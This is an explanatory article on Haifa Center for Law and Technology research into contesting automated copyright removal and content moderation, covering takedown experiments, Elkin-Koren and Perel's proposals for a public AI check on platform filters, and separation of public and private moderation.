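# Haifa Center for Law and Technology scholarship on contesting algorithmic decisions

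## The Haifa center and its studies of automated copyright removal

The Haifa Center for Law and Technology is a research institute in the University of Haifa's Faculty of Law. It works mainly on technology law and intellectual property. The faculty's page on the center describes it as the first in Israel to study how law and technology connect. One of its aims is to foster dialogue among academics, innovators, policymakers and businesses that can give legislation on new technologies a scientific basis. According to its *About Us* page, the center has nine full-time faculty members. One line of its research, which began with copyright, examines how people can challenge the decisions of automated systems and how a society can challenge the rules those systems apply.

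Niva Elkin-Koren, a copyright scholar, founded the center and directed it from 2003 to 2019. She remained a professor at Haifa until 2020 and then moved to Tel Aviv University, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. Two colleagues, Maayan Perel and Sharon Bar-Ziv, did much of the empirical work with her. *TILTing perspectives 2017* (2017), the intellectual-property blog IPKat's report on a conference in Tilburg, lists both as affiliated with the center. Perel also held a post at Netanya Academic College, and Bar-Ziv held one at Sapir Academic College. *Maayan Perel CV* (2020) lists several joint publications with Elkin-Koren.

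The copyright studies below came out between 2016 and 2018, while Elkin-Koren was director. "Contesting Algorithms", her proposal for a public system that checks what platforms want to remove, appeared in 2020, the year she changed universities. That paper and the ones that followed it continue work begun in Haifa, but the center did not produce them.

### How copyright removal works

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded to YouTube a 29-second home video of her two toddlers dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music sent YouTube a removal notice, and YouTube took the video down, restoring it only after Lenz had sent two counter-notifications. Elkin-Koren (2017) retells the case in *Fair Use by Design*, a lecture at the UCLA School of Law. The case provides most of the background needed to follow the Haifa research.

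Universal was using notice and takedown, a procedure for rightsholders under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A company that hosts other people's uploads is not liable for their infringements if it removes material promptly after a rightsholder complains. The host does not have to check whether the complaint is valid, and the act also protects it if it removes something by mistake but in good faith. If the uploader replies with a counter-notice, the host must restore the material unless the complainant sues within ten to fourteen days. Israel has no such statute. Elkin-Koren (2016) explained in *The New Frontiers Of User Rights* that Israeli courts hold a host liable if it knowingly contributes to an infringement. A host there therefore has much the same reason to obey notices, but no statutory duty to hear the uploader.

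Lenz responded to Universal by claiming fair use, a flexible exception in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed uses, such as parody, criticism and teaching. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Israel included a similar exception in its Copyright Act of 2007, which gave the Haifa researchers a new case for studying how automated enforcement affects fair use.

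A content filter acts before anyone complains. It compares each upload with a database of digital fingerprints taken from copyrighted works. When YouTube's filter, Content ID, finds a match, the rightsholder can block the video, track it or earn money from it. A strict filter would have detected the song in Lenz's clip but not that the clip showed a toddler in a kitchen. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, has published a set of user-made videos that it thinks filters should never block without human review.

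Lenz's two counter-notifications were individual contestation, in which the person affected disputes a single decision. They got her video restored but did not address the general practice, which is the concern of public contestation. That practice raises questions such as how much background music a home video may contain and who bears the loss when the software errs. Courts used to settle such questions in public, one case at a time. Lenz's lawsuit against Universal produced a rule when the federal appeals court held that rightsholders must consider fair use before they send a notice. Elkin-Koren worried that automated enforcement keeps most disputes from reaching a judge.

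The volume of requests makes that plausible. Rightsholders hire agencies whose software searches the web and files notices in bulk, and Google reported 558 million removal requests for its search results in 2015. In Israel, by contrast, plaintiffs filed 687 copyright suits of every kind between 2010 and 2013, and only 11% of defendants in the online infringement suits raised fair use. Filtering has since become a form of enforcement in its own right. Frosio's *Algorithmic Enclosure?* describes a shift to always-on systems that combine file matching with AI classifiers, while safeguards for users lag behind.

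### Why appeals and disclosure fell short

In "Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement" (2016), Perel and Elkin-Koren argued that a few very large platforms had come to act as both police and judge, though they are private companies that seek profit and may be biased. They defined decision-makers as accountable to the extent that they must justify their choices, answer for their actions and take responsibility for their failures.

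Researchers at the Haifa center judged automated copyright removal by its transparency, due process and public oversight. Transparency means that outsiders can learn what triggers a removal and who decides. Due process is the legal requirement of fair procedure, including notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Public oversight means that someone outside the company can examine the system and press for corrections. A good appeals procedure would provide much of the due process but very little public oversight.

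The barriers they named were technical, legal and practical. Outsiders cannot see the code, and a system that learns from data keeps changing, so even an accurate description becomes outdated. The law can forbid outsiders from probing the system themselves. One practical barrier, described in their 2017 companion essay, is that a platform can disclose so much information that nobody can use it.

US law already had a remedy for wrongful removals, the counter-notice, which was meant to give users' speech and fair use some protection, according to Communications of the ACM. Yet *Challenging The Black Box*, the Haifa law faculty's outline of the project, lists the counter-notice's failure among the obstacles to accountability. Someone who sends a counter-notice must supply a name, address and telephone number, declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake,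 and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. There is a reason for these demands, since a counter-notice forces the rightsholder to sue or give up. But the people who must meet them often have neither legal training nor the details of the complaint. Elkin-Koren added that the procedure is slow and has not deterred rightsholders from sending notices in bulk. When a platform filters on its own initiative, there may be no copyright notice to counter.

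Disclosure had different weaknesses. In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) observed that legal standards such as "substantial similarity" must become coded thresholds before software can apply them. Someone at the company chooses the threshold and so decides how the software interprets the standard. Publishing the source code would only partly explain how a learning system behaves, because its behavior also depends on the examples it has processed. Companies have also fought in court to keep their code secret. When the media group Viacom sued YouTube, the judge refused to order YouTube to hand over source code. Google's transparency reports show who asked for removals and how Google responded, but they cannot show what a filter blocked at upload, since that material never appeared.

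### Testing the sites from outside

As an alternative, Perel and Elkin-Koren proposed black box tinkering, which means testing a closed system from outside by feeding it chosen inputs and recording what it does. The political scientists King, Pan and Roberts had already studied Chinese censorship in a similar way, by submitting their own posts to Chinese websites.

The Haifa team ran its test in 2013 on video-sharing and image-sharing sites that Israeli web forums named as the country's most popular. A university ethics committee approved the plan, and the researchers told the platforms about the experiment once it was over, according to Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, an entry in a wiki of empirical research on copyright. Elkin-Koren describes the material in detail. There were three types of image:

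- an infringing picture of a known work, marked with a copyright symbol;
- a lawful picture without the symbol;
- a lawful picture with it.

The videos were of six types:

- a clip of 2 minutes 42 seconds that a fingerprint system ought to recognize;
- a similar clip taken from an existing copy, which such a system might miss;
- a short lawful video;
- a 19-second lawful video with a copyright notice;
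- a slideshow of lawful photographs over infringing music;
- a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers considered plain fair use.

If an upload failed, the researchers assumed that a filter had blocked it. If it succeeded, they left the item up for 72 hours and then sent the site a notice alleging infringement, even if the item did not infringe. They recorded whether the site removed the item, whether it notified the uploader, what reasons it gave and whether it offered a way to dispute the removal. Two weeks later, they tried to upload the removed items again to see whether the site would now block them.

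| What the sites did | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | about 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Removed lawful material after a notice | 25% (the toddler video) | about 33% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Half of the video sites left infringing clips online after a complaint, while a quarter of the sites that hosted the toddler video took it down. On the image sites, groundless complaints apparently succeeded more often than justified ones, but this comparison deserves little weight because the numbers behind it must be tiny. IPKat describes the sample of uploaded content as small, and the number of sites looks small too, since 12.5% is one site in eight and 11% is one in nine.

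A test this small can show that the safeguard failed in a particular case, such as when a site removed a lawful video after an unsupported complaint, and that platforms under the same law behaved differently. It cannot give a reliable rate for Israel in 2013, and it is very weak evidence about large platforms today, whose filters have changed a good deal since. It is also somewhat unclear what the researchers measured. An upload can fail for reasons other than a filter, and an employee who obeys every complaint may have removed a video after a notice. In that case, the problem is the incentives the law creates, and better software would not fix it.

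Testing of this kind also carries legal risks for testers. When Perel presented the work in Tilburg, she warned that it might breach the platforms' terms of use and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which can treat such testing as unlawful intrusion into a computer. She called for a safe harbor for research. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss other risks. Uploading a protected clip may itself infringe copyright. US law requires a takedown notice to come from the rightsholder or someone acting for them, and an experimenter may be neither. The DMCA also prohibits circumventing technical protection measures, and its exception for encryption research fits this sort of experiment poorly. Public contestation needs evidence about how a system treats many people, and if only the platform can authorize the tests, critics need its permission to collect that evidence.

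### Who sent the notices

After studying staged complaints, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren examined real ones in "Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement" (2018). They classified a random sample of 9,890 removal requests that Google Search received between May and October 2013 about pages on Israeli (.il) domains. They drew the sample from Lumen, a database of takedown notices, according to Copyright Evidence's *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*.

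Only 34% of the requests alleged a copyright infringement. The other 66% used the copyright form to complain that a page was inaccurate, defamatory or misleading, and in Tilburg Bar-Ziv gave parody videos and bad reviews as examples. People may have used this form because they had no other quick remedy. Copyright Evidence suggests a more specific reason, that Israelis could not use Google's separate form for Europeans invoking the "right to be forgotten", a right to have search engines drop certain links about oneself. The dates do not fit that explanation, because the European Court of Justice recognized the right against search engines in 2014, after the sample ends.

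A single sender filed about 65% of all the requests, some 6,500 of them. Since only 34% of the sample concerned copyright, at least 31% of it must have come from that sender and concerned something else. The sender therefore filed at least 47% of the off-topic requests, which made up 66% of the sample, and possibly almost all of them. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), a much larger US project, found the same pattern in its sample of requests to Google's image search, where one sender accounted for 53% of the requests and all of that sender's requests appeared to be off-topic. The Israeli figure is therefore good evidence that one determined complainant can flood the procedure, but weak evidence about how most complainants behave.

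The requests that did concern copyright look more orderly. Software accounted for 87% of them, and Microsoft sent the most. About 10% of the removals rested on questionable grounds, and about 5% of the sample probably involved no infringement at all. The researchers made these classifications themselves, since no court ruled on any of the requests. The US team found a similar rate, with a possible fair use defense in 7.3% of the requests it examined, but a sample of mostly pirated software is a poor guide to how often parodies or home videos are removed. At the volume Google reported for 2015, error rates of this size would still mean millions of doubtful requests a year.

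Removing links from search results also achieved less than the rightsholders presumably wanted, because in 85% of cases the material was still on the original page after Google had dropped the link. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren therefore saw two failures, in that lawful pages became hard to find and infringing copies remained available to regular visitors who knew where to look.

The sample is old, and it covers only one search engine, one country's domains and six months. Google's transparency report shows only 7,091 requests about Israeli pages from July 2011 to December 2013, fewer than the six-month sample from Lumen. The two records evidently count different things, and neither gives a reliable total.

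Nobody filed a counter-notice during the study period. This might mean that the remedy is too burdensome to use, as Elkin-Koren had argued, or that many site owners never knew that links to their sites had been removed. A search engine has no customer relationship with the sites it lists, and the DMCA does not require it to tell site owners when it removes a link.

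## Elkin-Koren's proposal for a public system to check content removals

On July 29, 2021, Manny Marotta posted a photograph of Adolf Hitler on Instagram with a caption reporting that Hitler had become leader of the Nazi Party, which had happened exactly a century earlier. Marotta, a history graduate, runs accounts called 100 Years Ago Live that cover old events as if they were the day's news. He is Jewish and sees the account partly as Holocaust education. Instagram removed the post within 20 minutes and rejected his appeal, citing its rules on "violence or dangerous organizations". In Racket News' *Meet the Censored* (2021), Marotta said he believed that an algorithm had reacted to Hitler's name and face and that no human had reviewed the case, though only Instagram could confirm this.

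Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) open *Speech Contestation by Design* with this case. They accept that platforms have good reason to act against Holocaust denial, citing a UNESCO finding that nearly half of the Holocaust-related content on Telegram denied or distorted the history, compared with 10–15% on moderated platforms. They leave open whether Instagram got this post right. Marotta could appeal, which is a form of individual contestation, but he had no way to dispute the rule itself, including how much weight Instagram should give to historical education when a post shows Hitler.

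Elkin-Koren had reached this diagnosis while still at Haifa. In an October 2019 talk at Harvard, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Contesting Algorithms*, she argued that a content filter often optimizes for a single goal, such as removing hate speech or material that rightsholders have identified, and neglects fair use and free speech. She added that there was no space to argue about what a piece of speech means or whether it is legitimate. In the abstract of the paper that followed, Elkin-Koren (2020), *Contesting algorithms*, she adds that the opacity of filters hides the trade-offs built into them. Every filter contains such a trade-off, because a threshold that catches more banned material usually also catches more lawful material.

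The 2023 article develops this into a contrast between how law and AI make speech norms. A court applies a definition to the facts, while a learning system derives a rule from examples that people have labeled. Two courts can read the same standard differently, and judges must give reasons that others can challenge. A filter applies its current rule to everyone at once and gives no reasons. The platform, which already enforces the rules and decides disputes, also writes the rule. On YouTube, 99% of copyright actions in the first half of 2021 went through Content ID. The system once flagged a law professor's video of experts explaining how to compare songs in infringement cases, though Elkin-Koren and Perel consider the video fair use.

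The contrast makes the law look somewhat better than it is, since very few disputes over uploads reach a judge. Elkin-Koren and Perel concede that ordinary legal procedures cannot cope with the volume, which is why they want to build the contest into the software. The contrast is also partly out of date. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that newer moderation systems receive their policy as written definitions, which a language model interprets. People can read and criticize a written policy much more easily than a trained threshold, although they still cannot see how the model will interpret it.

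### How the check would work

Elkin-Koren's remedy is an independent AI system that checks what the platform's filter wants to remove. Good Code (2019), a podcast that interviewed her a month after the Harvard talk, called it a "Public Artificial Intelligence". The talk and the 2020 abstract both describe an adversarial procedure, and the abstract says that it would deliberately introduce friction into removal. The detailed steps come from the 2023 article:

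1. The platform's content filter flags an item for removal.
2. The item goes to the public AI system, which judges it by norms that independent bodies, such as courts or civil society organizations, generate and keep up to date.
3. If the public AI system agrees with the filter, the platform removes the item.
4. If it disagrees, removal waits until the conflict is resolved, either by an algorithm that uses the two systems' scores or by a human reviewer.
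5. The operators update both systems with the result.

The fourth step leaves several questions open. Two systems built for different purposes may not score on the same scale, so someone would have to decide how much a 0.9 from one counts against a 0.3 from the other. That decision would be another hidden trade-off of the kind the design is meant to expose. Human review avoids this but costs more. It is also unclear how the step would work for filters that block material before it appears, since postponing removal would presumably mean publishing the item in the meantime.

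Elkin-Koren and Perel give three design principles for the public AI system. It should be a separate layer, so that nobody has to rebuild the platform's own filter. It should change as social norms change. And it should make disagreements visible without requiring any particular balance between values.

The benefits they claim come mostly from that last principle. Transparency reports give totals, but a second verdict on every removal would show which kinds of speech the platform removes but other people would keep. If the public AI system disagreed about thousands of posts like Marotta's, the record would suggest that Instagram treats a name and a face as enough reason to remove a post. Courts, regulators and the public could then publicly contest that rule. Elkin-Koren and Perel also expect the check to keep pressure on platforms and, over time, to bring their filters closer to a wider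 range of values.

They compare the design to an adversarial trial, in which each side presents its case to a judge or jury. The comparison holds best when a human settles the disagreement. If the scores settle it, there is no independent judge, and the two sides present numbers instead of arguments. The contest is also one-sided, because the public AI system receives only what the platform wants to remove and so would never review a threat that the filter had missed.

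Their other comparison, with generative adversarial networks, is looser. In such a network, one model produces artificial examples, such as fake photographs, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. In contesting algorithms, a second model likewise exposes weaknesses in the first, and both learn from the result. But both systems classify, and neither generates examples or trains to defeat the other. A closer parallel is a second doctor reading the same scan, with a third opinion when the two differ.

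### Why the two systems must make different mistakes

The number of lawful uploads cleared depends heavily on the public AI system. In an invented example, a platform flags 10,000 uploads, of which 500 are lawful. The public AI system disputes 80% of the lawful ones and, by mistake, 2% of the other 9,500. Human reviewers then decide every disputed case correctly, so they clear 400 lawful uploads. If the public AI system had instead learned to make most of the same errors as the platform and disputed only 20% of the lawful uploads, the reviewers would clear only 100.

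| | Disputes 80% of lawful uploads | Disputes 20% of lawful uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Removals postponed | 590 | 290 |
| Lawful uploads among them | 400 | 100 |
| Unlawful uploads among them | 190 | 190 |
| Removals confirmed | 9,410 | 9,710 |
| Lawful uploads still lost | 100 | 400 |

Without a check, the platform would have removed all 500 lawful uploads unless their owners appealed successfully. The better checker saves 400 of them and the worse one saves 100. But the worse checker would give the platform a higher figure to publicize, since an independent public system would have confirmed 97% of its removals instead of 94%. A high rate of agreement may mean that the filter is accurate, or that both systems make the same mistakes.

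Real data suggest the second case is a serious possibility. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labeled as porn, threats, rudeness and so on. They reviewed the posts themselves and judged about 16% acceptable under Bluesky's rules. They also gave the posts and the written policy to four general-purpose AI models. Their accuracy figures imply that the models would have disputed only about a quarter to a third of the mistaken labels, along with 2–4% of the correct ones.

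This is not a test of Elkin-Koren's design. Bluesky attached labels under its own rules rather than removing posts under copyright law, and some of the "mistakes" were probably disagreements about what counts as rude. Nobody had trained the models to look for wrongly flagged speech. Still, a good general-purpose model given the platform's rulebook would apparently miss most of the errors that a public AI system is supposed to catch.

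Using a model from a different company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more errors.

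Training data are one likely reason, though these studies do not establish the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on forecasting questions. It lists overlapping data from the public internet as a possible explanation, along with similar training methods and architectures.

The public AI system therefore needs its own training examples. If it learns from the platform's past removals, it will learn to classify the parodies the platform removed as infringements. Better material would include court rulings, successful appeals, and lawful parodies and lessons that independent people have collected and labeled. The fifth step of the procedure updates both systems with the same results, which will tend to make them more alike. To counter this, their operators would need to keep a set of trusted cases out of training and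 check regularly how often both systems get the same case wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar use of trusted examples. They also found that large commercial models shared few errors with small open ones, but the small ones were much less accurate, so a system that makes different errors is not necessarily a good checker.

### Whether software can recognize fair use

Even a public AI system with its own data may be unable to judge fair use. Burk (2019), in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, argued that fair use is hard to automate because it is a standard that courts apply to the facts afterward, not a rule that fixes the answer in advance. US law allows certain musical performances at agricultural fairs, and a program might use location data and event listings to check for that exception. It is much harder to program a test for whether someone has copied the "heart" of a book or damaged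 its market.

Burk considered whether a learning system could find patterns in past rulings without anyone coding the legal factors. Such a system would detect a resemblance to earlier cases, which he distinguished from a legal judgment, and its designers would still have to choose how to model the market and categorize uses. He also worried that people would get used to whatever the software allowed, which would gradually change fair use itself. The appeals court in Stephanie Lenz's case was more hopeful in its 2015 opinion, which suggested that computer algorithms could be a valid, good-faith way to consider fair use at scale, but the court later withdrew that passage.

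Yu (2020), in *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*, replied that copyright enforcement is already automated, at a scale people could not review by hand. Designers could begin with the exceptions that software handles well and leave the rest to the courts. Some data can even help identify the "heart" of a work, such as which passages Kindle readers highlight most often. Cheap automated assessments might also help people who cannot afford a copyright lawyer. Yu accepted that a system trained on its own output can amplify its early biases, and that one trained on parodies may produce very different results from one trained on textbooks.

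Yu has the stronger argument about contesting algorithms, provided that a human settles the disputes. The public AI system then only has to flag uploads that might be fair use, which is easier than deciding whether they are. If disputes are settled automatically using the two scores, Burk's objection applies in full.

Older doubts about whether machines can read context also need revising, though the recent evidence is mixed. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that were right with the share of violations found. Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Gemini scored higher because it found 67% of the violations, compared with 12% for Bluesky's system. But 45% of Gemini's flags were wrong, while Bluesky's system flagged no posts wrongly in this sample. Wrong flags are the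 more worrying error for a tool meant to protect lawful speech. None of these figures is precise, because the sample contained only 27 violations.

More encouragingly, detailed written rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts and brought them closer to human judgments. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, one might cite the definition of rudeness and the other an exception to it. Elkin-Koren and Perel want to make this sort of disagreement public, although the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

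Researchers have also begun to automate copyright exceptions. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a language-model system that retrieves court precedents and works through the four fair use factors in turn. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) presents an evaluator for the EU's parody exception. The evaluator gives the most weight to whether a work evokes the original and differs from it, then to humor, and the least to a fair balance of rights. The researchers chose those weights based on their own reading of the doctrine, which illustrates Burk's point that someone always has to make such choices.

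*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that moderation depends on context, time and intention, whereas a model learns from past language. New slang and jokes about the day's news will therefore remain hard for the model to classify. Updating it would help somewhat, but the difficulty is mainly another reason to keep human reviewers in the procedure.

### Power, money and delay

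Another worry is that a public AI system would let the state shape speech. Elkin-Koren and Perel acknowledge that a law forcing platforms to adopt particular trade-offs might be unconstitutional in the United States. They answer that their design only creates a procedure for contesting values and does not tell platforms which speech to prefer. This only partly answers the worry, because a duty to postpone removal makes a platform carry, at least for a while, speech it has decided to remove. The duty would also cover posts like Marotta's, which Instagram removed under its own guidelines. Elkin-Koren and Perel's companion design, separation of functions, limits the public system to speech law.

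Someone must also choose the values that the public AI system applies. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest having several public systems, each reflecting a different set of trade-offs. This would make it harder for one ministry or lobby to control the result, but somebody would still have to decide which groups may run a system and what happens when the systems disagree. A government could influence speech by picking only friendly organizations, even if it wrote no speech rules.

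Elkin-Koren and Perel do not say who would fund the system. The computing may be fairly cheap, at least for short posts. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to run a leading commercial model over 4,000 posts. At that rate, the 10,000 uploads in the invented example would cost roughly $40 to $160. Video would cost more, and paying people to review 590 disputes properly would probably cost more still. Elkin-Koren and Perel mention getting platforms to take part by making legal immunity conditional on contestation, or by fining companies that do not provide it.

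Delay can also cause harm. In the invented example, 190 unlawful uploads stay up while they await review. That might be tolerable for a pirated song but not for a video of an attack or intimate images posted without consent. Elkin-Koren and Perel would send all content subject to removal through the check, and they propose no exemption for urgent harms. They could reply that most removals would wait only for a second automated decision. A safer version would hide the most dangerous material during the review and set a deadline for the rest. But it would also weaken the protection for lawful speech in the categories where filters misclassify reporting as advocacy, including the category Marotta's post fell into.

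Nobody appears to have built such a system, which Elkin-Koren and Perel still presented as a proposal in 2023. The Bluesky study comes closest, since it compared outside models with a real platform's decisions, but it did so afterward and could not postpone any of them. It was also possible only because Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. On a platform that blocks uploads before anyone sees them, a public AI system would need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access to check removals.

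## Separating public law enforcement from private moderation

Contesting algorithms would check every removal, whether the platform was complying with the law or enforcing its own rules. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) proposed a narrower check in "Separation of Functions for AI", published while Elkin-Koren was still a professor at Haifa. An independent public tool would enforce speech law, while the platform's own system would continue to handle all other moderation. The design responds to a problem in US constitutional law.

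### Why the public part is hard to isolate

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech but generally leaves private companies free to do so. It binds a private body only if that body counts as a "state actor", for example because it acts on the government's behalf or does something that traditionally only the state did. The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019). Two producers had sued the nonprofit that runs Manhattan's public access television channels after a dispute over a film. The Court held that the nonprofit was not a state actor, because governments are not the only ones who have traditionally provided forums for speech. Lower courts have repeatedly refused to treat internet companies as state actors.

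But platforms also do work that resembles the government's when they remove material under court orders or at the request of officials. Google's transparency report lists 1,181 government removal requests for June 2010 and 25,534 for June 2018. Elkin-Koren and Perel distinguish this law enforcement from matching posts to the users most likely to watch them, which is a business matter, and from settling disputes between uploaders and the people who complain about them, which falls between business and law enforcement. In principle, a judge could apply the Constitution only to the law enforcement.

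Haifa Center scholars doubt that anyone could find the line between public law enforcement and private moderation inside a modern platform. The labels that train a platform's system to detect illegal posts also help it target advertising and choose what each user sees, and the results become new training data. In one of their examples, the recommendation system labels a lawful video "extremist" to find it an audience, and the removal system then treats that label as a sign that the video is illegal. The reverse can also happen, when the enforcement system marks a video as borderline and the recommendation system uses that mark to show the video to the people most drawn to extremism.

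Elkin-Koren and Perel's argument is plausible but partly conjecture. They admit that the public knows very little about how platforms moderate, and they rely on transparency reports, journalism and leaks. Some enforcement tools look easy to separate from private moderation. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, matches images against digital signatures of known images, which doesn't require data about what users like to watch.

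Public and private power can also mix without shared software. Officials can informally ask a platform to remove a post, or press it to ban illegal material in its community guidelines. The platform then removes the post under its own rules, and the user may have no clear constitutional claim against anyone.

### One upload, two versions of the remedy

Elkin-Koren and Perel offer two versions of the public tool. In one, the tool is a second layer with its own labels, goal and feedback. In the other, it starts from the platform's labels but makes its own predictions.

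Suppose a music teacher uploads a ten-minute lesson to YouTube that includes 40 seconds of a hit song to explain its chords. Content ID finds the match, and today the record company could block the video or take the advertising money.

With separate labels, Content ID would remain YouTube's business tool for arranging deals with rightsholders. The public layer would check the same upload using its own record of copyrighted works and a model of infringement that follows legal standards. If it classified the lesson as unlawful, the video would come down. Otherwise the video would stay up, and the result would be used to train only the public layer. Elkin-Koren and Perel do not say whether the record company could still block the lesson through Content ID. If it could, the public layer's decision would have little effect, so the power to block on copyright grounds would presumably have to move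 to the public layer.

With shared labels, the public tool would take the lesson flagged by Content ID and predict whether those 40 seconds infringe. It would learn from judges' decisions and from classifications by people working for nonprofit bodies such as libraries and universities. If it classified the use as lawful, YouTube could not remove the lesson for infringement.

Sharing labels is probably cheaper, since nobody has to build a second database of songs, but the tool would never receive videos that Content ID had missed. YouTube offers Content ID only to owners of a "substantial body of original material" that users upload often. If the teacher had copied a little-known songwriter instead, the public tool might never receive the video. Sharing also keeps the platform's labels, where Elkin-Koren and Perel think much of the mixing happens. If they are right, using separate labels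 would better address the problem they identify.

Elkin-Koren and Perel illustrate each version with a commercial product. Pex uses its own fingerprints to identify music and video across the major social platforms, which shows that a company other than YouTube can do the labeling. But they acknowledge that Pex built its tool to help rightsholders earn money. Recognizing a song is also much easier than deciding whether a lesson may use it. Utopia AI Moderator, advertised as "your rules, our tools", learns from the past decisions of a platform's human moderators. An outside company can therefore build a predictor from a platform's decisions. However, a tool that imitates those decisions is not independent, so Elkin-Koren and Perel would train it on different material. Neither product shows that software can apply public legal standards well.

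### What the public tool would lack

Elkin-Koren and Perel concede that the public tool may be less accurate than the platform's own system, because it would lack some information about speakers and viewers unless the law authorized access. How fast a post spreads and who watches it can help reveal what it means. When Instagram removed posts with hashtags that suggested nudity, users added accents and umlauts to get past the filter. Knowing what those users had viewed before might have helped Instagram detect the evasion.

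They reply that what looks like a bug to an engineer may benefit human rights, since developers would have to improve accuracy without sacrificing privacy. This is persuasive for information about viewers, because judging a video by who watches it comes close to guilt by association. It is less persuasive for information about speakers, because knowing who posted something can also keep lawful speech from being removed. Anyone who looked at Manny Marotta's account, for example, would have seen that his Hitler post belonged to a series of old news stories. Letting the tool read an account's public posts but not anyone's viewing history would keep most of the privacy benefit.

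Elkin-Koren and Perel also leave open who would own what the tool learned. The tool would run inside the platform, so the data would not have to leave, but it would learn from an enormous collection of other people's posts. Who owns the result affects one of their main hopes, that access to platform data would let competing moderation tools develop.

They do not expect platforms to adopt the design voluntarily, so it needs a legal mandate. Facebook reportedly turned down an offer to use Utopia, and YouTube could lose the money it now makes from fair uses that Content ID treats as matches.

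### Whether a public filter would become a censor

If the state mandates a filter and specifies how it works, the filter could do the censoring it is supposed to check. Elkin-Koren and Perel would let either the government or third parties build the tool. They expect it to remove unlawful content strictly, even when that content is profitable, but the tool can be no better than the law it enforces. The laws they list include Singapore's 2019 act on online falsehoods, which lets the government order sites blocked. A public tool built to enforce that act would automate the government's view of what is false. Even in the United States, a state filter that blocked uploads before a court ruled would resemble a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

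The best defense of the design is that it would make the state's role visible. If the government specified the filter, users would have a much stronger case that its removals were state action and could challenge them under the First Amendment. Informal government pressure on a platform doesn't give users that opportunity. The advantage depends on courts that are independent and reasonably quick, and without them the filter would mostly make censorship easier.

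Limiting the tool to stopping unjustified removals, as in the shared-labels version, would help more, because the tool could not silence anyone by itself. Like contesting algorithms, though, it would make platforms carry speech they do not want. The Supreme Court strengthened the objection to such duties in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), when it treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression protected by the First Amendment. Separation of functions partly avoids this conflict, because the platform could still remove the music lesson under its own guidelines.

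But that freedom also creates a loophole. Elkin-Koren and Perel themselves observe that platforms may choose to act under their terms of service instead of the law, because doing so strengthens their discretion. A platform that disliked the public tool's decisions could attribute more of its removals to breaches of its guidelines.

### How the two designs compare

In their 2023 article, Elkin-Koren and Perel set the two designs side by side.

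| | Contesting algorithms | Separation of functions |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Any removal the platform proposes | Only removals based on the platform's legal duties |
| Where the dispute takes place | In a public layer added to the platform's removal process | In an independent system outside the platform's private moderation |
| The platform's own rules | Open to public review | Left alone |

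The contrast is clearest for the separate-labels version. The shared-labels version also provides a second opinion only after the platform flags something, so it works much like contesting algorithms limited to questions of law.

Separation of functions would not have helped Marotta, because Instagram cited its own rules when it removed the post. Contesting algorithms would have sent the post for a second decision, so it does more for public contestation when a platform's guidelines are stricter than the law. Separation of functions is easier to defend in an American court because it leaves those guidelines to the company.

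### Audits and contracts

Both designs need new software and a law that makes platforms use it. In *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI* (2021), Perel and Yifat Nahmias, who worked at the University of Haifa's cyber law center, considered a lighter measure, the impact assessment, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. A US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, proposed such assessments for automated decisions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already required them in some cases. Impact assessments push designers to look for errors early, but they do not force a platform to host anything.

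Nahmias and Perel think impact assessments are too weak for content moderation, mainly because of who bears the losses. They imagine Jane, an activist whose posts about plastic waste start a useful public debate. If a platform wrongly deletes a few of them, Jane loses little and may simply repost them or give up. Her readers also lose something but are unlikely to find out. Personalized feeds make this loss harder to detect, because a user who does not see a post cannot tell whether the platform removed it or just recommended something else. Outsiders also have no common feed against which to check the company's assessment.

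An assessment made before launch can also miss how a word's meaning depends on context. Facebook deleted posts containing the word "dyke", which can be a slur against lesbians or a word they use proudly about themselves.

Nahmias and Perel would keep impact assessments but strengthen them in four ways:

- Companies would repeat them every few months or every year, because both the system and the speech it judges keep changing.
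- They would publish them by default and have to justify any exception for trade secrets.
- The public could comment, as it can on draft environmental impact statements under US law.
- Independent auditors would examine what the platform removes and blocks.

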